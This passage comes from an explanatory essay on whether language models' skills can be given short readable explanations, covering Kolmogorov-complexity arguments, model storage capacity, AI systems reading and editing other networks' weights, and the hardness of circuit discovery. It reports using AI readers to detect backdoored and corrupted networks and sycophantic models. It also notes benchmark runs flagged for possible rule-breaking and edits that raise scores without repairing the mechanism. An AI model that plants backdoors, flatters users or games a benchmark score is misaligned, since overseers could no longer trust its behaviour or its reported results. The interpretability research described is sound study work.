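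The objection matters for the couplet because the store must contain methods as well as facts. "Multiply the primes on the list and add one" is a trick that somebody had to invent. A model that has learned thousands of such tricks might combine them using other learned tricks. A short, well-understood program for looking up entries would then explain very little, since most of the mathematical skill would be in how the entries combine.

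Still, Kaarel's argument applies most strongly to a system that keeps reorganising how it thinks. A deployed model's weights stay fixed while it writes, so researchers have a finite object to study, however large. And the argument shows only that understanding the format isn't enough. For the network that adds modulo 113, researchers worked out both the format and the contents, and their account of the contents passed the tests.

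### What Legg's theorem proves

Wyeth also cites a theorem that seems to support the argument from complexity mathematically. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) studies infinite sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next symbol. It has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

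The complexity of a sequence, called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that writes it. The complexity $K(p)$ of a predictor $p$ is likewise the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses. Legg proved that if $p$ can learn every sequence with complexity up to $n$, then

$$K(p) > n - c$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $n$. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a million bits of complexity must itself have about a million bits or more. He also proved that little more than $n$ bits is enough.

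The proof constructs a sequence that a given predictor fails to predict. For example, suppose the predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses the previous symbol. Each symbol in the sequence is the opposite of the predictor's guess, so the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. The predictor is wrong every time, even though the sequence is very simple.

The same trick works on any predictor. A program can generate the opposing sequence by running the predictor and reversing each guess, so it is barely longer than the predictor. Every short predictor therefore fails on at least one sequence that a short program can generate, and a predictor that never fails on sequences of complexity up to $n$ can't be much shorter than $n$ bits.

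Wyeth applies this to language models. The program that trains a transformer is fairly simple, but people use the trained model, which can pick up many kinds of patterns from the text it is given. He suggests that something that versatile has to be complicated.

The theorem supports this less than it appears to, for reasons Legg himself gives. It concerns predictors that learn *every* sequence up to a certain complexity. A simple predictor can still learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, a sequence of a billion random bits followed by zeros forever has a complexity of about a billion bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 learns it. Human writing is a particular kind of sequence, and the theorem doesn't establish how complex a predictor for that kind must be.

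More importantly, the sequences that require a complex predictor take an extremely long time to compute. Legg shows that a single short predictor can learn any sequence whose program writes the first $n$ symbols in fewer than $2^n$ steps for all large enough $n$. After reading $n$ symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each. It keeps the programs whose output matches the sequence so far and uses the first of them to predict the next symbol.

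After 100 symbols, or about a dozen letters of text, a single guess by this method would require running up to $2^{101}$ programs for up to $2^{101}$ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total. So a short universal predictor for all practical sequences exists, but nobody could run it.

The same is true of proofs. A few pages of code could find a proof of any provable theorem by listing all possible proofs, shortest first, and checking each one. The program wouldn't need to store tricks like "multiply and add one", but it might take an impractically long time to reach Euclid's argument. A model that has stored the trick can skip the search. Another commenter on Wyeth's essay describes the same trade-off between storage and time in Blum's speedup theorem, which concerns problems that have no fastest program. There, a faster program replaces a long calculation with a look-up table.

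A fast answer therefore requires a large store, and claim 2 has to mean a description that is both short and quick enough to use. Legg's theorem doesn't rule out such a description for a language model. The better argument against it is that decades of work on Cyc and similar systems didn't produce one.

Legg also concluded that, in any consistent formal system that can express the question, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to a given complexity if that complexity is above some threshold. He puts the threshold on the order of 1,000 bits. This result again concerns predictors for every sequence, so people may still be able to prove narrower statements, such as that a program's second lines always rhyme.

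### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created the software Mathematica, has a different reason for doubting that trained networks have readable explanations. He calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its outcome much faster than by running every step.

His best-known example is Rule 30, which updates a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours:

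$$\text{new} = \text{left XOR (centre OR right)}$$

OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. Starting from a single 1 with zeros on both sides, the next three rows are 111, 11001 and 1101111. The middle cell's values start 1, 1, 0, 1 and continue with no obvious pattern. Nobody has found a substantial shortcut to the millionth value or proved that none exists.

Wolfram argues that machine learning fits together pieces of irreducible computation that happen to do what the training rewards. He compares this to building a wall from whatever rocks are lying around instead of from bricks. The wall stands, but there is no general reason for each rock's shape. If a network finds its rhymes this way, the best explanation for a step may be only that it works.

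An irreducible process can still have a compact description. The one line above, for example, describes Rule 30 completely. Rule 30 seems to lack a quick way to predict its result, but an explicit algorithm for a skill doesn't need one, because it can take as many steps as the network does.

The comparison with the wall is a more serious objection to a compact description, because a wall of odd-shaped rocks needs a separate description of every rock. The circles that some small networks use for modular addition are much more like regular bricks, but most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues tested had no such tidy structure. Nobody knows how much of the network's structure for writing verse is regular.

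### How much an 8-billion-weight model could hold

The size of the store is easier to estimate. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts a network can hold by training it only on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, whose details they chose at random. Because no rule can predict random details, one can calculate the minimum number of bits the network must have stored to get them right.

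Each invented person had one of 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 degree subjects and 263 employers, and one of two pronouns. To pick out one item from $D$ equally likely ones takes $\log_2 D$ bits, so the total is

$$16.0+7.6+8.2+6.6+8.0+1=47.6\ \text{bits (before rounding)}$$

plus a few more for the name. The biographies also stated the city where each person worked, but that was always the employer's home city. Once a network has learned the 263 employers' cities, this fact costs nothing extra for each person.

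Networks trained on each fact 1,000 times, in varying words, stored about 2 bits per weight, whatever their size or shape. At that rate, a person's details take up the equivalent of about 24 weights. The networks could also use the facts to answer questions, so they had not just memorised sentences. Networks trained on each fact only 100 times stored 1 bit per weight.

When the training data contained seven tokens of junk for every useful one, networks trained on each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful material as they did without the junk. Putting a special token at the start of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. A web address in front of a page might help a real model in the same way.

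*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a higher, more recent estimate from Morris and colleagues (2025). They separated what a model memorises from the general patterns it learns, and put the capacity of GPT-type models at about 3.6 bits per weight. They also report that models memorise until they reach this capacity and only then begin to grok, making the delayed jump to general rules that Nanda's team studied in modular addition.

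Applied to a model with 8 billion weights, about the size of Llama-3.1-8B, these figures give the following estimates.

| Assumption | Bits per weight | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues' estimate | 3.6 | 29 billion bits (3.6 GB) |
| 1,000 meetings with each fact | 2 | 16 billion bits (2 GB) |
| 100 meetings with each fact | 1 | 8 billion bits (1 GB) |
| 100 meetings, with junk text | 0.05 | 0.4 billion bits (50 MB) |

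These are capacities under artificial conditions, and nobody has counted the facts in Llama this way. In a real model's training data, some facts appear millions of times and others once. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that GPT-2-type networks stored about 1.3 times as much as Llama-type ones when each fact appeared 100 times in training. The second row still seems a reasonable central guess.

It is harder to say how much real knowledge 16 billion bits represents. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits, so a 7-billion-weight model could hold them. That figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. They estimate the combined length at 20.5 billion words, which implies less than 0.7 bits per word. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that memorising every fact in Wikidata,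 a large public database, would take about 1,000 billion weights. On that estimate, an 8-billion-weight model could hold less than 1 per cent of Wikidata. The two estimates count different things, but both imply that a language model can hold a very large number of facts.

A pronouncing dictionary is tiny in comparison. Suppose it lists 130,000 words, and an entry has eight letters for the spelling and seven symbols for the sounds, at 8 bits each. That comes to about 16 million bits, a thousandth of the central estimate. Given the dictionary, the tests for rhyme and metre are short:

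```
rhymes(a, b):  a and b are different words, and tail(a) = tail(b)
tail(word):    the sounds from the last stressed vowel onwards
scans(line):   there are ten syllables, and no word of two or more
               syllables has its main stress on an odd-numbered one
```

The tails of "last" and "passed" are the same. The second test is lenient because a one-syllable word can usually be either stressed or unstressed, and the couplet has only two longer words, "suppose" and "product". Written out properly, the code might take 2,000 characters, or 16,000 bits, which is a millionth of the estimate for the model's facts. Even on the lowest estimate in the table, the store is about 25 times the size of the dictionary.

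The figures also imply a limit on how far anyone could compress the whole model. Llama's developers release its weights as 16-bit numbers, which makes 128 billion bits. If the model contained 16 billion bits of random facts, no program that gave the same answers could be smaller than 16 billion bits, an eighth of the original. Real facts are less random than invented biographies, and many follow from other facts, as the working cities do, so the true limit is probably lower. But nothing suggests that it is close to the size of a program that people could read.

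Today's networks are tightly packed but still fall well short of the fully compressed object that Wyeth imagines as noise. Allen-Zhu and Li could round a network's weights to 8 bits each without losing any stored facts, although rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per weight. At 8 bits, a network filled to capacity uses about a quarter of its space for facts.

### Which parts of the couplet could be short code

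Almost every part of the couplet combines a short procedure with something to look up, and the proportions differ a great deal.

| Part | What short code could do | What it would have to look up |
|---|---|---|
| Metre | Count syllables and compare stresses | The syllables and stress of each word |
| Rhyme | Compare the ends of two words | The sounds of each word |
| Euclid's step | Multiply the list and add one | That this step is useful here |
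| Grammar | Put the parts of a sentence in order | How each verb and noun behaves |
| Choice of words | Rank the candidates by a total score | Meanings, associations and tone |

Metre and rhyme are the best candidates for a compact description, because their look-up table is moderate in size and every entry has the same format. Euclid's construction is even shorter. But the model has to write verse about any theorem, so it needs a stored entry for every proof it can't work out quickly, and a way to recognise which one applies.

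Grammar lies in between. A few rules cover the order of subject, verb and object in most English sentences, but there are also thousands of particular facts, such as that "depend" takes "on" and "consist" takes "of".

The choice of words depends almost entirely on the store. Ranking candidates by total score takes one line of code, but the scores have to reflect that "passed" can mean going by something without noticing it, that this suits a person running through a list, and that the word's other meanings, such as succeeding in an exam, don't interfere here. A program without this information would follow every rule in the table and still write bad verse. The example of the scales in the fish market also depends on the store.

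The table describes what a programmer could write. A faithful description of a model is likely to be longer, because it also has to reproduce the model's imperfect rhymes and wrong sums. A model might even store much of its rhyming as separate facts about pairs of words and never apply a general test. The experiments on Qwen-3 are some evidence against this, since they found features for particular vowels and consonants, each used for many words.

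Shared features like these are the best reason to think the store could be better organised than a list. The direction that leads from "king" to "queen" also leads from other male words to their female counterparts. A description can give that direction once and then place each word relative to it, instead of recording every pair separately. How much shorter this makes the description depends on what fraction of a model's associations follow from shared directions rather than being specific to one word, and nobody has measured that fraction for a large model.

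So the strong form of claim 2, that a program short enough for a person to read could reproduce the whole skill, is very probably false. The weaker form, that fairly short procedures operate on a huge but orderly store of information, is still open, and the evidence from capitals, sums and rhyme sounds gives it some support.

Even an orderly store would be far too large for people to check by hand. If each entry had 48 bits, like the invented biographies, 16 billion bits would hold more than 300 million entries. At one minute per entry, a person working nonstop would need over 600 years to check them all.

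## AI systems that read other networks

An AI system could work through 300 million entries much faster than a person, because many copies can run at once. But it would first have to work out what each entry means. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tried a simple version of this in 2023, when they had GPT-4 explain individual neurons in another language model from their activations on pieces of text. Their method describes each neuron, but not how neurons work together to find a rhyme.

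Newer systems take the activations themselves as input. Activation oracles, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues described in 2025, are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. You could give one the activation at the end of the couplet's first line and ask what sound the next line will end on. Natural-language autoencoders, from Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026), learn to describe activations without training on human-written descriptions. They resemble a sparse autoencoder with text in the middle, so a description is good if it contains enough information to reconstruct the activation.

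Both systems can read a model only after someone has run it on an input. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) point out in *Weight Oracles* that such systems can miss a hidden behaviour if nobody knows which input triggers it. A system that could read the weights directly would not depend on choosing the right input.

### Feeding weights to a language model

Kabra and colleagues trained a reader based on Qwen 2.5 3B, an open model with 3 billion weights. It reads very small transformers that assign each sequence of four tokens to one of ten classes. These transformers have one layer, two attention heads and vectors of eight numbers.

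Qwen normally receives each token as a vector of 2,048 numbers. The researchers cut each weight matrix of the small transformer into rows, and a trained layer converts each row into a vector of that length. They then add a label vector that identifies the row's matrix. Qwen receives the resulting vectors alongside an ordinary question, as if they were tokens. Each training step uses a different small transformer, so Qwen can't memorise the answers.

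Qwen first had to learn the dot product, which makes up most of the computation in a network. For example, the dot product of the weights (2, −1, 3) and the activations (1, 4, 2) is found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, which gives 2 − 4 + 6 = 4. Qwen's accuracy stayed at chance for about 2,000 training steps and then jumped to about 92 per cent, much as happens in networks that grok modular addition. Qwen never learned the dot product without the label vectors.

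The researchers next asked Qwen to compute a whole feed-forward block in one forward pass, and its accuracy plateaued at 45 per cent. The block only adds to the vector it receives, so that vector alone reveals part of the answer. A classifier that ignored the block's weights scored 45.1 per cent, and Qwen was apparently also relying on the input vector alone.

Splitting the computation into steps solved the problem. To simulate one run of the small transformer, Qwen now runs five times, once for each multiplication by a weight matrix. Ordinary code rescales the results, applies the non-linear functions and passes the output to the next step. This system predicted the outputs of unseen transformers with 99.0 per cent accuracy.

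This shows that a language model can extract usable numbers from weights, but it explains very little about the transformers. The programmers already knew the order of the steps when they wrote the surrounding code, and a few lines of matrix arithmetic would reproduce the outputs perfectly. The result confirms only the first of the four claims.

Kabra and colleagues also trained a version to answer diagnostic questions, such as whether a network has neurons that never activate. They then used it to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular token triggers. None of its training networks had a backdoor. Given one backdoored and one clean network, it rated the backdoored one more suspicious 93 per cent of the time for a standard type of backdoor, and 81 per cent for a mixture of four types. To catch 94 per cent of the standard backdoors, it also had to flag 20 per cent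 of the clean networks.

The result on the mixture fell from 81 to 73 per cent when the researchers started the diagnostic training from the reader that had learned to simulate networks, though one might expect that skill to help with diagnosis. Most of the questions concerned unusual statistics in the weights, which a reader can notice without following the computation.

### Weight-space programming

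Weight Oracles need special training. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT argued in a blog post, "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming", that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can work with weights without such training. In weight-space programming, as they define it, a general-purpose language model reads, edits or writes another network's weights directly, without gradient descent.

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, lists the post's eight experiments, which fall into three groups.

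| Activity | Task | Astra's reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Name the game each of four networks plays | 4 of 4 |
| Reading | Name the shape each of three image generators draws | 3 of 3 |
| Reading | Name the training language of three small language models, and find the heads that copy text | Language right in 6 of 6 attempts, heads exactly right in all three |
| Reading | Say which of two language models flatters its user | 0 of 4 from weights alone, 3 of 3 pairs when it could inspect attention |
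| Repairing | Fix a network that drives a car into a ramp and stalls | Success in all 1,024 test runs |
| Repairing | Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | From 7.9 to 48.1 per cent on the test MATH-500 |
| Writing | Write networks that play three video games | 517 points at Breakout, against 25 for a trained network |
| Writing | Write a network that plays Go | Beat a trained network of equal size after 50 rounds of test runs |

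In the first experiment, Astra received only the network's weights, printed as text, and a description of the network's inputs and outputs. It had much more help in other experiments. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, cite Matthew Honnibal's criticism that only three of the experiments used raw weights alone. In all the language-model experiments, Astra could analyse the weights with Python, and for Qwen it could also run the model.

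Three papers tested these claims within weeks. Kundu repeated the experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on new networks. Kundu wrote the grading rules in advance and gave Claude three to five attempts on most tasks. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested how the same model reads image classifiers. Both papers are single-author preprints, and most of Ahmed's results come from a single run in which Claude had no tools. Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, used Astra itself but had only three days, and they call their findings preliminary.

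### Finding the heads that copy

The best evidence that an AI system can read part of a mechanism comes from copying heads, also called induction heads. If a text contains "Euclid proved" and later "Euclid" again, such a head helps the model predict "proved". The copying head needs an earlier head that records, at each position, which token came just before. It can then locate a position whose previous token was "Euclid" and copy the token there.

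Kundu trained three small language models, one each on Python code, English, and Japanese in Roman letters. Each had 24 attention heads. Before giving Claude the weights, Kundu removed the parts that convert characters to vectors and back, so nobody could run the models on text. Claude could do arithmetic on the weights in Python but could not feed any input through a layer. It had to base its answers on the weights, whereas it had based the programs it wrote for attention heads earlier in the year on samples of each head's attention.

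To check the answers, Kundu ran the complete models on random characters repeated twice and measured how much each head attended to the character it should copy. One head in each model passed the threshold, and Claude named that head in all 15 attempts. It often named other heads too, but in every attempt, each head it named scored higher than each head it left out.

Claude multiplied the matrices that determine which tokens an attention head attends to and what information it moves, then checked which earlier heads could supply the signal that a copying head needs. The prompt had not suggested this method, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues published in 2021. Astra also used it in the MIT experiments. Both models probably encountered it many times in training. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez says Astra's abilities probably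 emerged only because it had been trained on earlier experiments by people.

The result is still genuine even though Claude knew the method in advance, because it had to find the right head among 24. But what it knew also misled it. In the Python model, it missed the strongest head that looks one character back because it had concluded that such heads must be in the first layer, and this one was in the third.

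AI systems can sometimes identify an altered network without correctly explaining what was changed. Kundu gave Claude three pairs of small Gemma models, with one model in each pair trained to agree with whatever answer the user suggested. Claude picked the right one from the weights alone in all six attempts, a task at which Astra had failed. It also named an attention head as responsible each time, but none of those heads passed Kundu's test. When Claude could inspect attention, it named different heads, and all of them passed. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to spot deliberately corrupted language models. It picked out one such model in all ten runs, but it never found the trigger or described what the corrupted model would do.

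### Answers from memory

Claude showed a serious weakness on the same three language models. When Kundu asked what language each had learned from, Claude answered "English" all 15 times. It had noticed a useful clue, that the Python model distinguished about 75 to 100 characters and the others only 26 to 38, but it took both ranges as signs of English.

Kundu investigated this habit with networks for four simple control tasks. The first version gave every network eight inputs and four outputs, some of them unused, so that the number of inputs and outputs wouldn't reveal the task. Those dimensions accidentally matched LunarLander, a well-known benchmark, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. A second version used ten inputs and five outputs, which happened to match a different benchmark, and Claude named that one in 21 of 28 attempts.

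In the second version, Claude was right in all seven attempts where it considered that some inputs might be unused, and wrong in all 21 where it didn't. In one correct attempt, it made a very good argument that training never changes the weights attached to an unused input, so those weights should still have their initial mathematical pattern. Claude looked for that pattern, counted six inputs whose weights had changed, and named the task that uses six. It can therefore reason from weights to an answer, but it usually stopped at the first familiar explanation that fitted.

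Claude also relied partly on recall to identify three of four networks that play Atari games. These networks read the console's 128 bytes of memory. Claude found the bytes with the largest weights, then recognised byte 99 as the ball's horizontal position in Breakout because it remembered published maps of the console's memory. It never identified the Ms. Pac-Man network, and it remembered no map that fitted that game.

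Ahmed designed a clear test of such guesses. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and its standard numbering puts vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at the other six. Claude read a network trained on it and correctly reported that the output weights fall into those two groups. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network worked just as well, and Claude found the new grouping. But it still used the class names from the standard numbering, so it misidentified all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. For example, it identified the automobile and the truck as a deer and a horse.

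So Claude had found the groups in the weights but supplied their meaning from memory. This was a single run, and the question had encouraged Claude to name a well-known dataset.

In another test, Claude only had to say what a network's images showed, and naming the dataset was optional. The network classified satellite images into six types of land with 99.57 per cent accuracy. Claude said with 70 per cent confidence that the network had learned from photographs of animals. It correctly found that one feature responds to green and favours output 4, but it called that output "frog" when it means trees.

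Claude did some of the smaller calculations well. For example, it worked out that one network had received only about three training updates. Each layer keeps a running estimate of how much its activations vary. The estimate starts at 1 and keeps 90 per cent of its old value at each update. If the activations hardly vary, the estimate after three updates is about 0.9³, or 0.729, and Claude found values near that. Ahmed found no sign that Claude had followed signals through the middle of a network. Claude said it had read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the rest. Nobody could easily trace 125,000 weights in one reply without a calculator, so a reader able to run Python might do better.

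Astra made similar mistakes on games it could not have known. Goworek and colleagues confirmed that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 can name the game for all four of the original networks, and that both do no better than chance when the weights are shuffled. They then invented three games and trained networks to play them. Astra worked out where things appear on the board, which a simple heatmap of the first layer also shows. It mostly missed the rules, such as what each action does, and often named a familiar game that didn't fit.

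These errors matter for a poem because any AI reader trained on recent papers will already know the famous account of how a language model rhymes, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku picked "rabbit" at the line break. If asked how Gemma 2 2B rhymes, the reader may give the same account, although tests at Gemma's line break found no sign of such a plan. A version of Ahmed's renumbering could check for this by training two small models, one on couplets with ordinary rhymes and one on couplets whose last words match by an invented rule, such as having the same number of letters. A reader that describes rhyme sounds in both models is relying on memory.

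### Repairs that go around the fault

An AI that reads a network produces a description that someone can check against the network. If the AI repairs the network instead, the result is a better score, which it could achieve without understanding what the network was doing.

One of Kundu's repairs concerned a car in a valley whose engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill. It has to swing back and forth to build up speed, but the trained network always pushed right and never reached the top. Claude diagnosed this correctly from the weights and the game's code. In all five attempts, its fix turned one neuron into a detector for the car's direction:

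$$h=\tanh(1000\,v)$$

$h$ is almost exactly 1 when the car is moving right at a speed $v$ of 0.01, and almost exactly −1 when it is moving left at the same speed. The repaired network pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, and it reached the top in at least 99.9 per cent of the 1,024 test runs. In four of the five attempts, Claude had disconnected everything else the network had learned.

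Claude fixed a spacecraft-landing network in a similar way, by rebuilding from memory a landing program that comes with the simulator. The share of successful landings rose from 0 to 85.6 per cent. Kundu calls these edits "grafted controllers, not repairs". Encoding such a program correctly in weights without testing it is difficult, but Claude didn't need to understand how the old network worked to replace its method.

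The improvement of Qwen3.5-0.8B attracted the most attention. Qwen tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space, and 93 per cent of its answers to MATH-500 problems reached the 32,768-token limit. Astra could run the model on practice problems for up to 50 rounds. It traced the repetition to a single direction that the feed-forward blocks in layers 15 and 19 write, and subtracted that direction from some of their weights. This changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the total. Afterwards, 33.1 per cent of the answers reached the limit, and Qwen's score rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

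When Kundu set Claude the same task, Qwen's score rose from 6.7 per cent to between 51.4 and 58.1 per cent, depending on how many rounds of testing Claude could use. But Claude had left the internal direction alone. It changed the scores of two tokens at the output: "Wait", with which reasoning models often begin another check, and the marker that ends the reasoning. It also multiplied all the output scores by a constant. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $s$ is the constant, the token's probability becomes

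$$p_i=\frac{e^{s z_i}}{\sum_j e^{s z_j}}$$

Reducing $s$ has the same effect as raising the sampling temperature, which anyone can do without changing the weights. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 4 and 2, the first has a probability of 88 per cent when $s$ is 1 and 73 per cent when $s$ is 0.5. A lower $s$ therefore makes a model caught in a loop more likely to leave it.

Kundu tested the multiplication by itself to see how much it contributed. Qwen scored 20.9 to 22.1 per cent, so a change of temperature accounts for about a third of the gain in mathematics. It accounts for nearly all of the gain on a test of following instructions. Goworek and colleagues also cite another critic, Pyke, who found that the gain from Astra's edit shrinks sharply under other sampling settings.

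Two edits in different parts of the model therefore raised the score by similar amounts, so we can't tell from the score which of the two AI systems understood Qwen better. Astra's edit is better evidence of understanding, because Astra located something specific inside the model and changed very little else. But Astra had found a cause of repetition, and neither edit required knowing how Qwen does mathematics. Qwen must already have been able to solve the extra problems.

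A control with another model supports this. Gemma 3 270M rarely repeats itself, and Astra's edits raised its MATH-500 score only from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent, according to *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude's edits didn't help either. The MIT team concluded that editing can remove an obstacle to a skill a model already has but may not be able to create a skill it lacks.

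A reader that understood a model's weights should be able to tell in advance which of those situations it is in. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested this as part of a set of 42 tasks, by mixing impossible repairs with difficult ones. Three Claude models scored about 0.5 out of 1, which is what guessing would give. The strongest of them, Opus 5.5, scored 0.74 for reading networks and 0.83 for writing them, but only 0.40 for repairs, and no system's repair of a language model came close to what gradient descent could do. (The benchmark gives zero to any run flagged for possible rule-breaking until someone reviews it, so the true scores may be higher.)

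Edits can also be narrower than they look. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) compared edits made by AI systems with ordinary training. The AI systems edited language models so that the models could do a task without first seeing examples of it, but the edits did not work when the prompts were worded differently.

### Programs written as weights

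Writing a network from scratch requires even less knowledge of how trained networks work, because the writer can choose the method. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the code for the game Breakout and a description of a network's layers, and in one reply it produced all 20,486 weights for a network that plays the game. They repeated this three times and got average scores of 514, 550 and 307. They also asked for networks to play versions of the game with left and right swapped or the board upside down. These networks did just as well, so Astra was not recalling a network it had seen.

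Only 815 of the original network's weights are nonzero, and many have values in the hundreds, which makes the neurons act like switches. A network trained on the game uses nearly all its weights, and half of them are smaller than 0.08 in size. This difference suggests that Astra first worked out a program and then translated it into weights. Earlier models could work out a program but couldn't translate it into weights. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 wrote a Python program that scored 580 at Breakout, but the networks it wrote scored only about 31.

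Goworek and colleagues then gave Astra's network to Claude Opus 5.5 and to a separate copy of Astra, and asked each to translate it back into Python. The two could analyse the weights but couldn't run the network. Claude took about six minutes and Astra about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tried. In outline, they do this:

```
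direction = which way the ball is moving
column    = where it will land, after any bounces off the walls
move the paddle towards column
```

Two neurons track the direction and four predict the column. Astra described the same design when it wrote the network, which is evidence that the readers recovered the network's steps as well as its outputs. Both readers noted that the network ignores the bricks. They also translated much worse networks, written by other models, into programs that made the same mistakes, which suggests the translations were faithful.

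This is the closest any of these experiments comes to recovering the algorithm behind a language model's skills. AI systems recovered an explicit algorithm from weights, quickly and with strong evidence that it was the right one. MIPS had done this for small trained networks by following a fixed series of steps, whereas Claude and Astra had to choose the steps themselves. But the network they translated had started out as a program, so they knew there was a program to find, and nothing in the network was shared between tasks or spread over many neurons. Astra did much worse on the three networks that had learned invented games through training.

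Kundu's experiments fit the same explanation. Every network Claude wrote in them implements a textbook method, and Claude did worst on the one task for which it knew no good formula. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) tested games that had never been published, and it likewise describes the written networks as "programs in network form". One of these networks lost most of its success after a single round of ordinary training.

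This approach struggles with skills that are hard to state as rules. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, its three attempts averaged 49.6 per cent accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82 per cent, and a trained network of the same size gets 96.7 per cent. Choosing a good word for a line of verse seems more like recognising a badly written 9 than moving a paddle, because it depends on many slight preferences. So even if an AI system could write a small network for rhyme and metre, that would not show that it could write one for the other skills a couplet requires, let alone find those skills in a network that had learned them.

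### How big the networks were

The table sets the networks in these experiments beside a fairly small model that can write verse.

| Network | Weights | What an AI reader achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers read by Weight Oracles | about 2,000 | Predicted the outputs, with code supplying the steps |
| Kundu's Atari networks | 13,586 | Named three of four games |
| Breakout network written by Astra | 20,486 | Recovered the whole algorithm |
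| Ahmed's image classifiers | about 125,000 | Found groups of outputs, often misnamed them |
| Kundu's small language models | 7.1 million | Found the copying heads |
| Gemma 3 270M | 270 million | Told which of two versions agrees with its user |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 800 million | Removed a cause of repetition |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | No reader has explained how it writes verse |

Qwen3.5-0.8B is slightly larger than the smallest models researchers have tested on rhyme, so AI systems can already do something useful inside a network of that size. But they achieve much less in larger networks. The only complete algorithm came from a network with 815 non-zero weights, and Llama has about ten million times as many. Hindustan Times reports that the edited models are thousands of times smaller than Astra.

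No current model can take in all of a large model's weights as text at once. In Kundu's most compact format, each weight takes about 2.6 tokens, so Llama's weights would take up 21 billion tokens. Reading them once at the price Kundu paid would cost about $84,000, which a large company could afford.

However, a reader with Python can search the weights without printing them and look only at the results, as Claude did when it found the copying heads. The number of components to search may also grow more slowly than the number of weights. Llama-3B has over 400 times as many weights as Kundu's language models but only 28 times as many attention heads.

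Such a search requires a description of what to look for. Claude knew what a copying head looks like in the weights because people had worked that out and published it. Nobody has published a similar description of the part of a model that prefers "rabbit" to "habit", so an AI reader would have to work one out itself.

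## Limits on finding and checking an explanation

A more capable AI might be better than any person at working out what an unfamiliar part of a language model looks like. But some searches may take too long for any person or AI, and people would still need a way to check what the AI found.

### Searching for a circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how much computation it takes to find a circuit. They worked with feed-forward networks, which have no attention and are simpler than transformers. In one version of the task, the reader receives a network $M$, a single input $x$ and a size limit $u$, and must find a part $C$ of the network such that

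$$|C|\le u\quad\text{and}\quad C(x)=M(x)$$

or report that there isn't one. For the couplet, a similar task would be to find 50 components that still produce "passed" without the rest of the model.

Anyone can quickly check a proposed answer by running the part and the whole network on $x$, but finding an answer can be much harder. Adolfi and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a part exists is NP-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every other problem whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly. A method that always solved it in time limited by a fixed power of the network's size would also solve many problems in scheduling, routing and code-breaking. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, which would mean that no AI could find one, but nobody has proved this.

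The task becomes harder still if the part has to match the network on every input. Even checking an answer can take too long, because 100 yes-or-no inputs can be combined in about 10³⁰ ways. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that, for many versions of the task, finding a circuit close to the smallest one is hard.

Each component is either in the circuit or out of it, so the number of possible circuits doubles with each added component. Six components allow 64 circuits, and the 24 attention heads in the small language models that Claude searched for copying heads allow about 17 million. GPT-2-small has 144 heads, which allow about 2 × 10⁴³. A computer that tested a billion circuits per second would need about 7 × 10²⁶ years to test them all, and one a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more heads in the same time.

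A search through a large number of candidates can still be fast if the method skips nearly all of them, as someone looking up a word in a dictionary skips most pages. But if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, NP-completeness means that no method can be fast for every network.

### Settling for a less than minimal circuit

A reader can make the search much shorter by asking for less. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a toy network that has two yes-or-no inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components:

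$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=0$$

The network combines all six components with XOR ($\oplus$), and everything cancels except $x_2$. Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 give the right output on every input, so it is easy to find one but hard to find a small one, and "small" can have four meanings.

| Kind of circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
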